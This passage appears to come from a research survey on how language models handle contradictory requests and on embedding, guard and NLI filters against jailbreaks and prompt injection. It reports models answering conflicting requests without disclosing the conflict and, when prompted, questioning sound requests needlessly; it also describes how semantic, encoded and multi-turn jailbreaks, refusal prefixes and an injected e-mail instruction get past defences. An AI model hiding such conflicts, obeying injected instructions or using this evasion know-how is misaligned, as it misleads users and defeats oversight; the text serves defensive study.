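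FAITH has a serious gap as a practical defence because it acts at the words that state the false item, which someone must already have identified. In the main experiments, every premise was false and the researchers knew where they had planted the error. A deployed system would have to guess which words were false, and if it suppressed "1921" in a question with a true premise, the model might lose correct information. The experiments don't measure how often that would happen.

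A system might intervene when the model is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues found that the larger Llama 2 model was less certain when it gave a wrong answer to a film question, and their best measure of uncertainty predicted these errors with an AUROC above 0.9. But calculating that measure requires sorting several sampled answers into correct and incorrect ones, so it can't be used when the correct answer is unknown. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can also give wrong answers with high certainty, even to questions they can otherwise answer correctly.

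## Requests whose own conditions conflict

A false premise conflicts with the facts, so a model has to know those facts to spot it. A request can also be impossible to satisfy without containing anything untrue, if its conditions contradict each other. Everything needed to find the contradiction is in the request itself.

### A request that no answer can satisfy

A request is unsatisfiable, not just difficult, if no possible answer meets all its conditions. *SEIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, makes this distinction in its guidance for a model that judges requests. A tight word limit only makes a request difficult, but a demand for one sentence in three paragraphs makes it impossible to satisfy.

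Suppose a travel assistant receives this request: "Plan a trip to Italy lasting three nights. Spend at least two nights in Rome. Spend at least two nights in Florence." Any two of these sentences are compatible. A three-night trip has room for two nights in either city, and a longer trip has room for both. All three together are impossible because the two cities need at least four nights and the trip has only three.

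Researchers call these sentences a minimal unsatisfiable core: no answer can meet all the conditions, but one could if any single condition were dropped. Checking conditions two at a time will never expose such a conflict. Even the judge in *SEIF* might miss it, because its guidance allows a verdict of "conflict" only when at least one pair of conditions is mutually exclusive.

A similarity filter has even less evidence of the conflict. Like the question about Einstein's 1920 prize, the request is on the right subject, so a topic filter should admit it. Changing "three" to "four" would make the request satisfiable, but the filter would have to add up the nights and compare the total with the limit to tell the two versions apart. Cosine similarity doesn't do this arithmetic, and the usual training on related texts does little to make an encoder store the result. Embedding each sentence separately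 wouldn't help either, because a filter would probably just rate the sentences about Rome and Florence as similar, even though the two stays compete for the same nights.

The language model behind the filter then has to detect the conflict, tell the user about it, and avoid inventing an answer that only appears to meet every condition. A model that plans two nights in Rome and one in Florence may have detected the problem without mentioning it. Another might mention the problem and still produce a three-night schedule that lists two nights in each city. Most experiments measure only one or two of these abilities, and none of those below puts a similarity filter in front of the model.

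### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, tested separately whether models notice conflicting constraints and whether they tell the user about them. They wrote 100 requests for e-mails, stories, plans and similar texts, and GPT-4o added constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that each contradicted an existing one, and human annotators corrected any ambiguous cases. In one request, the e-mail must have exactly five sentences, but the final constraint requires at least ten. Adding one contradiction at a time to the end of a request produced 864 conflicting requests.

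In the first test, the models only had to say whether a request contained a conflict. He and colleagues scored them with

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where precision, *P*, is the share of flagged requests that really contain a conflict, and recall, *R*, is the share of conflicting requests that the model flagged. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. A model that answered "yes" every time would average about 66%, so Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 67.1%, did hardly better than that. The published scores imply that it flagged about 91 of the 100 requests without a conflict. By the same calculation, Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged about 26 and DeepSeek-R1 about 8.

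In the second test, the models received the conflicting requests as ordinary tasks. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning any problem in 97.5% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, the best at detecting conflicts, also didn't mention them most of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet told the user about the conflict in 45% of cases, usually by asking which condition to keep. Some models mentioned conflicts more often when a request contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of its responses to requests with one or two conflicts and 64% of its responses to those with five or six.

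When a request's conditions conflict, a model that answers without comment has to break at least one of them. He et al. tested three types of conflict, with the constraints in both orders, and found that models were more likely to follow the later constraint. With conflicting evidence, however, models tended to favour the text that came first.

An instruction to check for conflicts and ask the user about them changed the models' behaviour sharply, but it also made them question sound requests:

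| Model | Asked about a conflict, without the instruction | Asked about a conflict, with it | Asked about a sound request, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

At these rates, models would ask more needless questions than useful ones unless requests with conflicting conditions made up more than about 21% to 36% of the total, depending on the model. Few services are likely to receive that many.

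The same gap between detecting a conflict and reporting it appears when a prompt assigns two opposing roles. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) told five small and mid-sized models to represent both sides, such as the buyer and the seller, and gave neither role priority. When the researchers asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, 72% of responses acknowledged a conflict. When the models carried out a task in those roles, only 22% of responses stated the conflict, and another 36% hinted at some tension.

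In 45% of the task responses, the models took one side. A further 30% looked like compromises, but 35% of those still leaned towards one role. On questions about buying and selling, the lean was usually towards the buyer. A user who saw only the answer could easily mistake it for balanced advice. But opposing roles conflict less strictly than the conditions in the request for Italy in three nights, because an assistant can be somewhat cautious and somewhat helpful at once, so not every answer that didn't mention the conflict was a mistake.

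In *VCIFBench*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) tested newer models on stricter conflicts. They gave ten models 100 unsatisfiable requests about short videos, without hinting that anything was wrong. Thirty of the requests contained a three-way conflict like the one in the Italian trip. Only 60 of the 1,000 responses pointed out a conflict. The models usually followed some of the conditions and ignored the rest.

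Most of the ten were fairly small open models, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro were among them. Even if those two had produced all 60 detections, they would have missed 140 of their 200 conflicts. Failing to mention a conflict is especially misleading here because the models often fail at possible requests too. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the ten on possible requests, met every condition only 53% of the time. When an answer fails to meet a condition, the user can't tell whether the request was impossible or the model made a mistake.

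### Contradictions on a map

A model can miss a contradiction because it can't do the reasoning that would reveal it. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (June 2025), Lin, Tao and colleagues tested models on descriptions of fictional maps. For example, suppose P is 5 units east of Q, Q is 3 units east of R, and R is 2 units east of P. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. The distances should add up to 0 because the loop ends where it starts, but they add up to 10.

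Lin and colleagues gave the models 380 inputs, each describing *n* places with *n* contradictory relations, one more than needed to fix every position. The models had to say where one place lay relative to another, or output "INCONSISTENT" if they found a contradiction. The middle column below comes from a separate test with consistent maps described in the same way.

| Model | Wrong east–west answers on consistent maps | Contradictions flagged |
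|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.0% | 98.95% |
| o1-mini | 6.3% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.7% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 15.0% |

The three models trained to reason at length did best in both columns. GPT-4o got most of the consistent maps wrong, so it probably missed many contradictions because it couldn't follow a long chain of positions. Its 15% is therefore weak evidence of whether it would report a conflict it had found.

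The high scores should also be read with caution. Lin and colleagues told the models what to do if the information was inconsistent, which makes the task much easier than noticing a contradiction without warning. The detection test apparently included no consistent maps, so a model that always wrote "INCONSISTENT" would have scored 100%. The inputs may not have been very varied either. The fictional map in the other tests had 20 places, which form exactly 380 ordered pairs, so all the questions may concern a single map.

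### A contradiction in a chain of rules

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave models less help. They tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on short logic problems. In simplified form, a problem contains these statements:

1. If A then B, if B then C, and so on up to F.
2. A is true.
3. C is false.

The rules imply that C is true, so the third statement contradicts the other two. Each problem also contained at least one irrelevant rule, and random strings replaced the letters. The model had to say whether F was true by answering "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct.

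Of the seven instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, six never gave the correct answer and the seventh gave it once in 320 trials. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Yet most of the sixteen models had little trouble with consistent chains of up to 128 rules, and all seven instruction-tuned models got every 128-rule chain right.

That contrast is less informative than it looks. The correct answer to every consistent problem was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would score perfectly on those problems and fail every contradictory one. The instruction-tuned models may have followed the rules carefully and missed the contradiction, or they may just have tended to answer "True". They were also limited to 128 output tokens, compared with 6,144 or more for the reasoning models, which left them little room to check anything.

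The scoring rule is open to dispute. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so "True" is formally valid. Most people would still want a model to stop at such premises, but Islam and colleagues never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. They caution that the scores can't establish whether a model detected the contradiction, and that finding the cause of the errors would require an experiment with balanced answers and varied prompts.

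The position of the contradictory statement made a large difference to some models:

| Reasoning model | Correct when the contradiction came first | Correct when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 5% |

Each percentage rests on 20 trials, so the small differences in the last two rows are too small to interpret. The first four models did better when the contradiction was next to the question, while two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-14B and a version of Phi-4, did better when it came first. A developer therefore can't assume that moving a doubtful statement to the end of a prompt will make a model detect it.

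### Misleading comments in code

Contradictions also occur in requests for code, where a comment may not match what the program does. For *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, Jialin Li, Jinzhe Li and colleagues (2025) built 1,800 faulty programming problems from 600 ordinary ones. A third contained a false comment or hint that contradicted the code. The others lacked a piece of information, which made them incomplete but not contradictory.

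They posed each faulty problem with and without an instruction to check for errors. The table gives the results for the contradictory problems only.

| Model | Fault reported, without the instruction | Fault reported, with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 16% | 75% |
| o3-mini | 14% | 70% |

Without an instruction to look for contradictions, o4-mini scored 16% on the programming problems, far below its 98.95% on the maps, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. With the instruction, it scored 75% on the same problems. GPT-4.1 reported almost three times as many contradictions with the instruction as without it.

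Jialin Li and colleagues scored only the faulty problems, so the gain may have come with false alarms like those in *ConInstruct*. Leaving a conflict unreported is also not always a failure. If the model recognises that a comment is wrong, ignores it and writes correct code, the user still gets a working program. Not reporting the conflict is riskier when the code follows the comment, or when the comment was what the user meant.

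### Reasoning that continues after the fault is found

A model that finds a fault may keep reasoning for a long time instead of reporting it. The CODE attack showed that planting contradictions in retrieved documents can make reasoning many times longer, and an ordinary user could cause a similar effect with a badly written request.

Most of the evidence concerns missing information. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes 2025 research by Fan and colleagues on questions that lack a necessary premise, such as how long a journey takes when the distance isn't given. The models often identified the gap early but, lacking a way to stop and ask, repeatedly doubted themselves and guessed what the user might have meant.

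The programming problems had a milder effect. When a problem was faulty, DeepSeek-R1's average response grew from 1,756 to 2,493 tokens (42%), and o3-mini's grew by 29%. For most of the other 13 models, the increase was below 13%. These averages include both contradictory and incomplete problems, and part of the extra length is the explanation of the fault.

A few examples also involve a real contradiction. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) asks models to explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true. In two responses by Qwen 3.5 models, a promising explanation appeared about 6% and 7% of the way through. The models spent the rest redrafting it, considering alternatives and rechecking the statements. Two selected examples can't show how common this is, and some checking is useful.

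In the logic problems, the small version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its limit of 8,192 tokens in 33 of 40 trials with a contradiction, although these problems contained only a handful of rules. This result is suggestive, but the limit was unusually small, and the model also reached it in 17 of 20 trials with a consistent chain of 128 rules. Islam and colleagues excluded the trials that reached the limit from the accuracy scores and didn't compare reasoning lengths on matched problems with and without a contradiction.

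None of these experiments shows a model reasoning forever, and any real system would cut it off at some limit. The practical risks are higher costs, slower answers and responses that stop before reaching a conclusion.

### Separate checks and newer models

Reasoning models did better than others on the maps and the logic problems, but training a model to reason doesn't generally make it more likely to decline to answer. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), on contradictions in tax problems, cites a test of 20 models on many kinds of unanswerable questions, in which reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Working through a problem can expose a contradiction, but the same training may teach a model to treat every problem as answerable.

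One remedy is to solve the problem and check it for contradictions in separate calls. *Solving versus Verifying* describes a system that does this for tax problems and withholds the answer if the check finds a contradiction. The system abstained on 70% to 83% of contradictory problems, and its accuracy on sound ones fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. That drop looks much smaller than the 22% to 53% rate of needless questions in *ConInstruct*, although tax problems have clearer rules than requests for e-mails and stories. The second call also removes some of the savings that led developers to use similarity filters.

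*EARS* (2026) describes Abstain-R1, a training method that rewards a model for replies that decline an incomplete request and for replies that ask a useful follow-up question. It is uncertain how well such training transfers. *Solving versus Verifying* cites other work in which a model learned to abstain but did so less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

Many of the low scores above come from older models, such as GPT-4o, or models small enough to run on one graphics card. Current frontier models are much better at arithmetic and logic, so they would probably find most of the contradictions on the maps and in the rule chains if asked. They may still fail to mention contradictions during ordinary tasks, because in *ConInstruct* even models that were good at detecting conflicts seldom mentioned them. The few tests of newer models give mixed results. There were only 60 detections in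 the 1,000 video responses, but models in RPCBench on average detected most of the recommendation requests that contradicted the data or themselves.

Impossible requests matter more with agents, which may act on them instead of just answering. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version to carry out and one to decline. The models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should decline, and none got both versions right in more than 60% of pairs. Every model except Claude Opus 4.7 was better at acting than at abstaining. The tasks cover eight categories, so these scores don't measure performance on contradictory requests alone. None of these experiments includes the strongest models available in autumn 2026. None has tested an agent on a text request like the Italian trip, with a three-way conflict, no warning and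 a satisfiable version for comparison.

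## Prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors built on embeddings

Someone who asks for an impossible trip to Italy has probably made a mistake, but operators also have to screen prompts from people who mean to misuse a model, and many use embeddings to do so. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), distinguishes attacks by where the malicious text enters. In a direct injection, the user types it. A jailbreak is a direct injection aimed at the model's safety training. In an indirect injection, the text is in something the model retrieves, such as an e-mail.

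An attack need not contain a contradiction, and a contradictory prompt need not be an attack. Detectors built on embeddings can miss both.

### Known attacks, learned patterns and approved topics

A database filter flags any prompt whose embedding is close to that of a known attack. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* tested such a filter on small models, with 74 attack prompts for each. On the larger of these models, about 25% to 30% of the prompts still obtained a forbidden response. The paper tested the unprotected models on different, simpler prompts, so these figures don't show how many attacks the filter stopped. Having a second language model review each response worked better, with 0% of the prompts obtaining a forbidden response from two of the models.

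A classifier learns from many prompts that people have labelled harmful or benign. It takes the embedding of a new prompt and estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. The prompt doesn't have to resemble any particular stored attack.

A topic filter works the other way round and admits only prompts close to an approved subject. The railway assistant built by Russo and colleagues has one, because its users asked for protection against off-topic questions and other misuse. The system retrieves *n* passages *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for a query *q* and rejects the query if

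(1/*n*) Σᵢ cos(*q*, *p*ᵢ) < 0.3

After the model writes an answer, the system computes the same average with the answer in place of the query. If that average is below 0.5, the user gets a standard refusal instead of the answer. This second check is meant to catch invented or off-topic answers.

A low average can mean that the question is off-topic or that the retriever found poor passages for a good question. In the first round of testing, users reported unnecessary refusals. They saw an improvement after the developers changed the retriever and the model's instructions. The three rounds of testing measured answer quality and did not include attacks.

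### A railway question with a conflicting instruction

Suppose a user of the railway assistant writes, "Summarise the braking rules for wet rails, but use the values for dry rails." Trains brake less well on wet rails, so an answer that followed this instruction could be dangerous. No experiment has put this prompt to the three detectors, but the way they work suggests what they would do:

| Detector | What it compares the prompt with | Likely decision |
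|---|---|---|
| Database filter | Known attacks | Accept, because attacks seldom resemble questions about braking |
| Trained classifier | Patterns learned from labelled prompts | Accept, because the wording is harmless |
| Topic filter | Retrieved railway passages | Accept, because the prompt is about railways |

The check on the answer would probably fail too, because a summary with the wrong braking values would still share its subject and most of its vocabulary with the passages. The drift guard approved every reversed instruction, which shows that changing a value can change an embedding very little.

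A prompt can also combine a legitimate question with an attack that a detector would have caught if it were sent alone. Let *t* and *a* be embeddings of the railway topic and a known attack, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If the railway question dominates the prompt, the prompt's embedding might point in the direction of 3*t* + *a*. Its cosine is then 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 with the topic and 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with the known attack. The topic filter accepts the prompt, and a database filter with a threshold of 0.8 misses the attack.

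With the weights reversed, the database filter would catch the attack, but the topic filter would still accept the prompt, since 0.32 is above 0.3. Real encoders don't mix texts this neatly, and even a good railway question has a cosine below 1 with the passages. A lenient threshold can let an attack through, as in this example, while a strict one can cause needless refusals.

### What a trained classifier can use

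A cosine with a fixed reference text is a weighted sum. If the reference *r* and the prompt *x* both have length 1, the score is *r* · *x*, so the reference text's own embedding supplies the weights. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, also starts from a weighted sum, but training chooses the weights *w* and a constant *b*:

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

In the three-coordinate example from the encoder tests, cosine similarity ranked a reversal above a paraphrase, but a trained classifier could separate the two. The second coordinate, polarity, was 0.14 for both the original and the paraphrase, and −0.14 for the reversal. A classifier trained to recognise positive instructions could learn the weights (0, 10, 0) with *b* = 0. It would then give the original and the paraphrase a probability of 0.80, and the reversal 0.20.

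This works only if the encoder has kept the information and the classifier can learn from the training examples to use it. Cao's weights for negation suggest that many encoders keep some of it. Classifiers built from decision trees can also make the effect of one number in the embedding depend on another, which a weighted sum cannot do.

A classifier that receives one embedding still can't detect a conflict with a second text. In the toy example, it has learned to distinguish "do" from "don't", but it has no information about which of the two was in the original instruction. To detect the conflict, it would need both embeddings as input, like the classifier that Zihan Zhang and colleagues trained on pairs of queries to catch poisoned cache entries.

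### An early classifier and a faster successor

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) collected 467,057 different prompts, 23.5% of them malicious. They embedded the prompts with three encoders and trained three classifiers on each set of embeddings. The best result came from a random forest trained on OpenAI embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.637 for logistic regression on the same embeddings.

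Ayub and Majumdar also report a precision and recall of about 0.87 for the random forest. These figures must be averages over benign and malicious prompts, because the AUROC would have to be above 0.8 if they described malicious prompts alone. Such averages make a detector look better here because 76.5% of the prompts were benign.

When Ayub and Majumdar plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, they saw no clear boundary between malicious and benign prompts. One of their plotting methods kept only about a quarter of the variation in the embeddings, so a boundary could exist in the variation it discarded.

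The figures for Reflex-Guard, a detector from August 2026, are much higher. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (*Reflex-Guard*, 2026) trained seven classifiers on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 benign prompts, using a small encoder that turns each prompt into 384 numbers. They tested on 2,568 harmful prompts from other collections and another 2,000 benign ones. They classified a prompt as harmful if its estimated probability of being harmful was at least 0.25. The times below are averages on a modest graphics card and include all overheads.

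| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Flagged prompts that were harmful | AUROC | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting | 95.9% | 95.2% | 0.990 | 70 ms |
| LightGBM | 95.8% | 95.1% | 0.990 | 55 ms |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 0.984 | 53 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 96.3% | 0.969 | 89 ms |

The method in the last row is the closest to a database filter. It classifies each new prompt by the labels of the five nearest training prompts. With the same encoder and data, it missed 14% of the harmful prompts, compared with about 4% for the best trained classifier. Its database also contained benign prompts, which an ordinary database of attacks lacks.

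Embedding-based detectors have a speed advantage over guard models such as Llama Guard 2, which runs a full language model on each prompt and takes 255 ms, according to Ahmed and colleagues. The figures in their abstract, 95.9% recall in 37.6 ms, combine the recall of one classifier (HistGradientBoosting) with the time of another (LightGBM) and leave out some overheads. The slowest 1% of prompts took at least 285 ms with every classifier.

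Logistic regression flagged 5.4% of benign prompts. If 100 of 10,000 incoming prompts were harmful, it would catch about 95 of them and raise about 535 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms would be correct. Ahmed and colleagues suggest sending cases near the threshold to a person or a slower model.

The test may also have been easier than real traffic. All the benign prompts came from one collection and all the harmful ones from others, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising each collection's style. The harmful test prompts included 800 based on Bengali queries. If none of the benign prompts were in Bengali, the classifier could have caught these by language alone. The gap between an AUROC of 0.764 in 2024 and 0.990 in 2026 therefore doesn't measure two years of progress. The two studies also tested for different things, one for prompt injection and the other mostly for openly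 harmful requests.

### Attacks that look like ordinary requests

Ahmed and colleagues then tested HistGradientBoosting on three kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. It caught all 60 harmful requests that had a string of machine-chosen characters attached. It also caught all 100 harmful prompts written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, when the system decoded them first, but only 7% without decoding.

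The third kind places a harmful request inside a harmless-looking scenario, such as research or teaching. At the default threshold, the classifier caught none of these 60 prompts. It estimated their probability of harm at 0.05 on average, compared with 0.79 for the prompts with machine-chosen characters. The benign framing had moved the embedding away from those of the harmful prompts in the training data.

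Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 prompts with no false alarms among 2,000 benign prompts. This conflicts with their other figures. At a threshold of 0.25, a precision of 95.2% implies about 120 false alarms among the 2,000 benign test prompts, and lowering the threshold can't remove any of them. They also state that most of the 60 prompts had probabilities between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. Some of the figures may come from different test sets, but until someone repeats the experiment, the result at the default threshold is safer to rely on.

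### The August 2026 audit of input-side defences

Other kinds of defence also have trouble with attacks of this type. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call a jailbreak prompt semantic if it is fluent text, about as predictable as ordinary writing, and contains no short passage whose removal would make it harmless, because the harmful content is the meaning of the whole prompt.

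One study collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. It then added six published defences, none of which compares embeddings, and checked whether the assumption behind each one held.

| Defence | What it assumes about an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | It sits in a short ending that a few changed characters will break | 15.2% |
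| Erase-and-Check | It sits in a short ending, and deleting this exposes the harmful request | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | It disappears when a model fills in masked words | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | It breaks when a model rewords the prompt | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | It is improbable text | 11.5% |
| Sequential monitor | It looks more harmful as the conversation goes on | 42.1% (different attacks) |

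SmoothLLM shows how a defence can have a mathematical guarantee and still fail. It makes *N* copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. If α is the probability that the changes break the attack in one copy, the vote stops the attack with probability

Σₜ C(*N*, *t*) α*ᵗ* (1 − α)*ᴺ*⁻*ᵗ*, summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* of the *N* copies. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives a probability of 99%, but an α of 0.3 gives only 15%. A few misspelled words hardly change what a fictional scenario means, so α is close to 0 for a semantic jailbreak and the vote mostly repeats what the undefended model would have done.

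Erase-and-Check deletes more and more of the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains each time. In the audit, the share of successful attacks was the same whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The filter also gave every shortened version of a given prompt the same verdict, which fits the idea that these attacks have no harmful part that can be separated from the rest.

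The two smoothing methods that rewrite the prompt fail because these prompts mislead the model through their meaning. A good paraphrase keeps that meaning, and filling in masked words tends to restore it.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. It equals *eᴴ*, where *H* is the quantity that DecoPrompt minimises. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, because fluent jailbreaks are no more improbable than ordinary prompts. Its original designers had warned that it wouldn't work on attacks written by people.

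The sequential monitor faced attacks that spread a harmful request over four harmless-looking messages. After message *i* it updates a running total,

*G*ᵢ = max(0, *G*ᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than part of an ordinary conversation. It stops the conversation when *G* reaches a limit. When each message looks innocent, ℓᵢ stays near or below 0 and the total never builds up. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and 15.1% of those that didn't. Pratap and colleagues chose this method of adding up the evidence themselves, so another version of the monitor might do better. They report no success rate for the same attacks without a monitor, and the 42.1% can't be compared with the other rows.

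Small differences in the table probably mean little. Without a defence, Gemma 4 refused all the attacks, but it accepted 5% of them behind the perplexity filter. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model accept more of them, so the change most likely reflects variation between runs. The largest increase is harder to attribute to such variation. SmoothLLM raised the share of successful attacks on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%, perhaps because misspellings weakened the model's own tendency to refuse.

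Choosing a different model had a larger effect than adding a defence. Without a defence, four of the six models refused all 100 single-message attacks, while Granite 4.1 accepted 56. But one of those four, DeepSeek-R1, complied with 75.7% of the attacks spread over several messages.

Pratap and colleagues suggest screening for intent with embeddings or entailment in later work. Embeddings alone may not be enough, since 60 prompts went undetected in the Reflex-Guard test.

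### Harmful meaning without a contradiction

A jailbreak set in a fictional story can be entirely consistent and make no checkable false claim about the real world. It conflicts with the service's rules on what the model may help with, so a perfect contradiction detector given only the prompt would let it through. The same detector would flag the railway user's request for wet-rail rules with dry-rail values, although that user may have meant no harm.

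| Prompt | Contradiction in the prompt? | Harmful purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rules for wet rails with values for dry rails | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Forbidden request presented as fiction | No | Yes |
| Summary of at most fifty words that quotes two hundred | Yes | No |

Most of the jailbreaks described here therefore belong to a related but separate problem. The attacks in the audit rely on role play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios, rewording, changes to the start of an instruction and requests split over several messages. None of these methods requires a contradiction, though a particular prompt may contain one. No survey appears to have counted how often jailbreaks depend on contradictions, so any percentage would be a guess.

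In one exception from 2024, known as "fallacy failure", models asked for something false may supply something true instead.

### Guard models and contradictory responses

A clearer contradiction occurs when a response checked by a guard model opens with a refusal and then provides the forbidden content anyway. The refusal doesn't make the content any less harmful, so it shouldn't change the guard's verdict.

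In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues found that adding a sentence of refusal to a harmful response can make guard models judge it harmless. They tested nine guard models on 282 harmful responses, using three refusal sentences, and counted a failure if any of the three changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. The failure rate ranged from 4.9% to 37.7%. For the most affected guard, adding sentences that weren't refusals changed the verdict in only 0.7% of cases.

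The training data probably explains this. One widely used dataset contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on it can learn to treat a response as safe because it contains a refusal, without checking the rest. The two guards trained on a dataset with more varied safe responses had the lowest failure rates, barely higher than their rates with unrelated sentences.

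These guards read the whole response, including both sides of the conflict, and don't use a similarity threshold. They still have a weakness like the embedding classifier's, in that harmless-looking text outweighs harmful content beside it. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by switching off the parts of each guard that responded to the refusal. Across seven guards, this lowered the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% and hardly affected their ability to recognise harmful responses. The method requires access to the guard's internals.

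### Injected instructions and narrow detectors

An indirect injection often conflicts with a trusted text, the user's request. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks Gemini to summarise unread e-mails, and one of them contains an instruction that makes the model forward private messages to the attacker. Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could obey this instruction, because forwarding a message is an ordinary action and the instruction would be legitimate if the user had given it.

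A classifier trained to separate harmful prompts from benign ones may label an injected instruction as benign. To recognise the attack, a detector needs information about who wrote the instruction and what the user asked for. Some defences use a natural language inference (NLI) model to find and remove injected instructions.

Detection is easier when the detector is built for one task. An assistant that only summarises e-mails never needs to send one, so a detector could flag any attempt to send one without judging whether the text sounds harmful. A general assistant often sends e-mails, so the same rule would block much of its normal work. The railway assistant's topic filter is also narrow, but it restricts only the subject of a prompt, not the instructions in it.

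Even a narrow detector has to withstand attackers who adjust to it. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well on a fixed set of attacks failed when the attacks changed slightly. The results for Reflex-Guard and the 2024 classifier come from fixed collections of prompts, so they probably overstate the protection against someone who can keep trying. Google's researchers trained Gemini on attacks, but they also recommend defences in the application and the systems that run the model, because they don't expect any one layer to stop every injection.

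## Filters that test entailment instead of similarity

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts as a single input and tests whether they agree, rather than how similar they are. Developers have used these models to remove injected instructions from retrieved text and to find documents that disagree.

### How an NLI model compares two texts

The first text is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The model computes a raw score *z* for each label (entailment, neutral and contradiction) and converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

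p(label) = exp(*z* of that label) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all three labels)

Developers train the model on large collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. Early NLI models turned each sentence into a vector and compared the vectors, according to *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025). Most current ones are cross-encoders, which process both sentences together. They can match "withhold" in one sentence with "administer" in the other and learn that this difference, which a comparison of separate embeddings can miss, decides the label.

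The example below uses the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" as the premise. The reversal's cosine similarity comes from the audit by Frias, and the other numbers are invented.

| Hypothesis | Cosine | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness" | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
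| "Anyone with a tight chest must not receive the trial medicine" | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "The clinic's car park closes at eight" | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

A filter that requires high entailment accepts only the paraphrase. A filter that merely rejects contradictions also lets the car park through.

A filter that tests only whether the original entails the rewrite could miss a weakened obligation, one of the drift guard's worst categories. "You must get approval" arguably entails "you should get approval", but the reverse doesn't hold, so testing both directions could catch the change.

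Real NLI models are less reliable than this example suggests. Frias tried one in place of the drift guard, and it did no better than chance on the held-out set. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025), every cross-encoder except one NLI model handled negation well. However, that test measured retrieval, which the NLI model had not been trained for.

*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports results on a harder test, in which pairs differ only slightly and the negation applies to part of a clause. A model passes a premise only if it labels all of that premise's hypotheses correctly. A standard NLI model passed 25.0% of the premises, and extra training on negation raised this only to 27.1%.

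NLI models are also designed for complete sentences. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compared correct sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris" with the bare answer "Paris". The NLI models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.27. A filter that requires mutual entailment could therefore reject a correct short answer.

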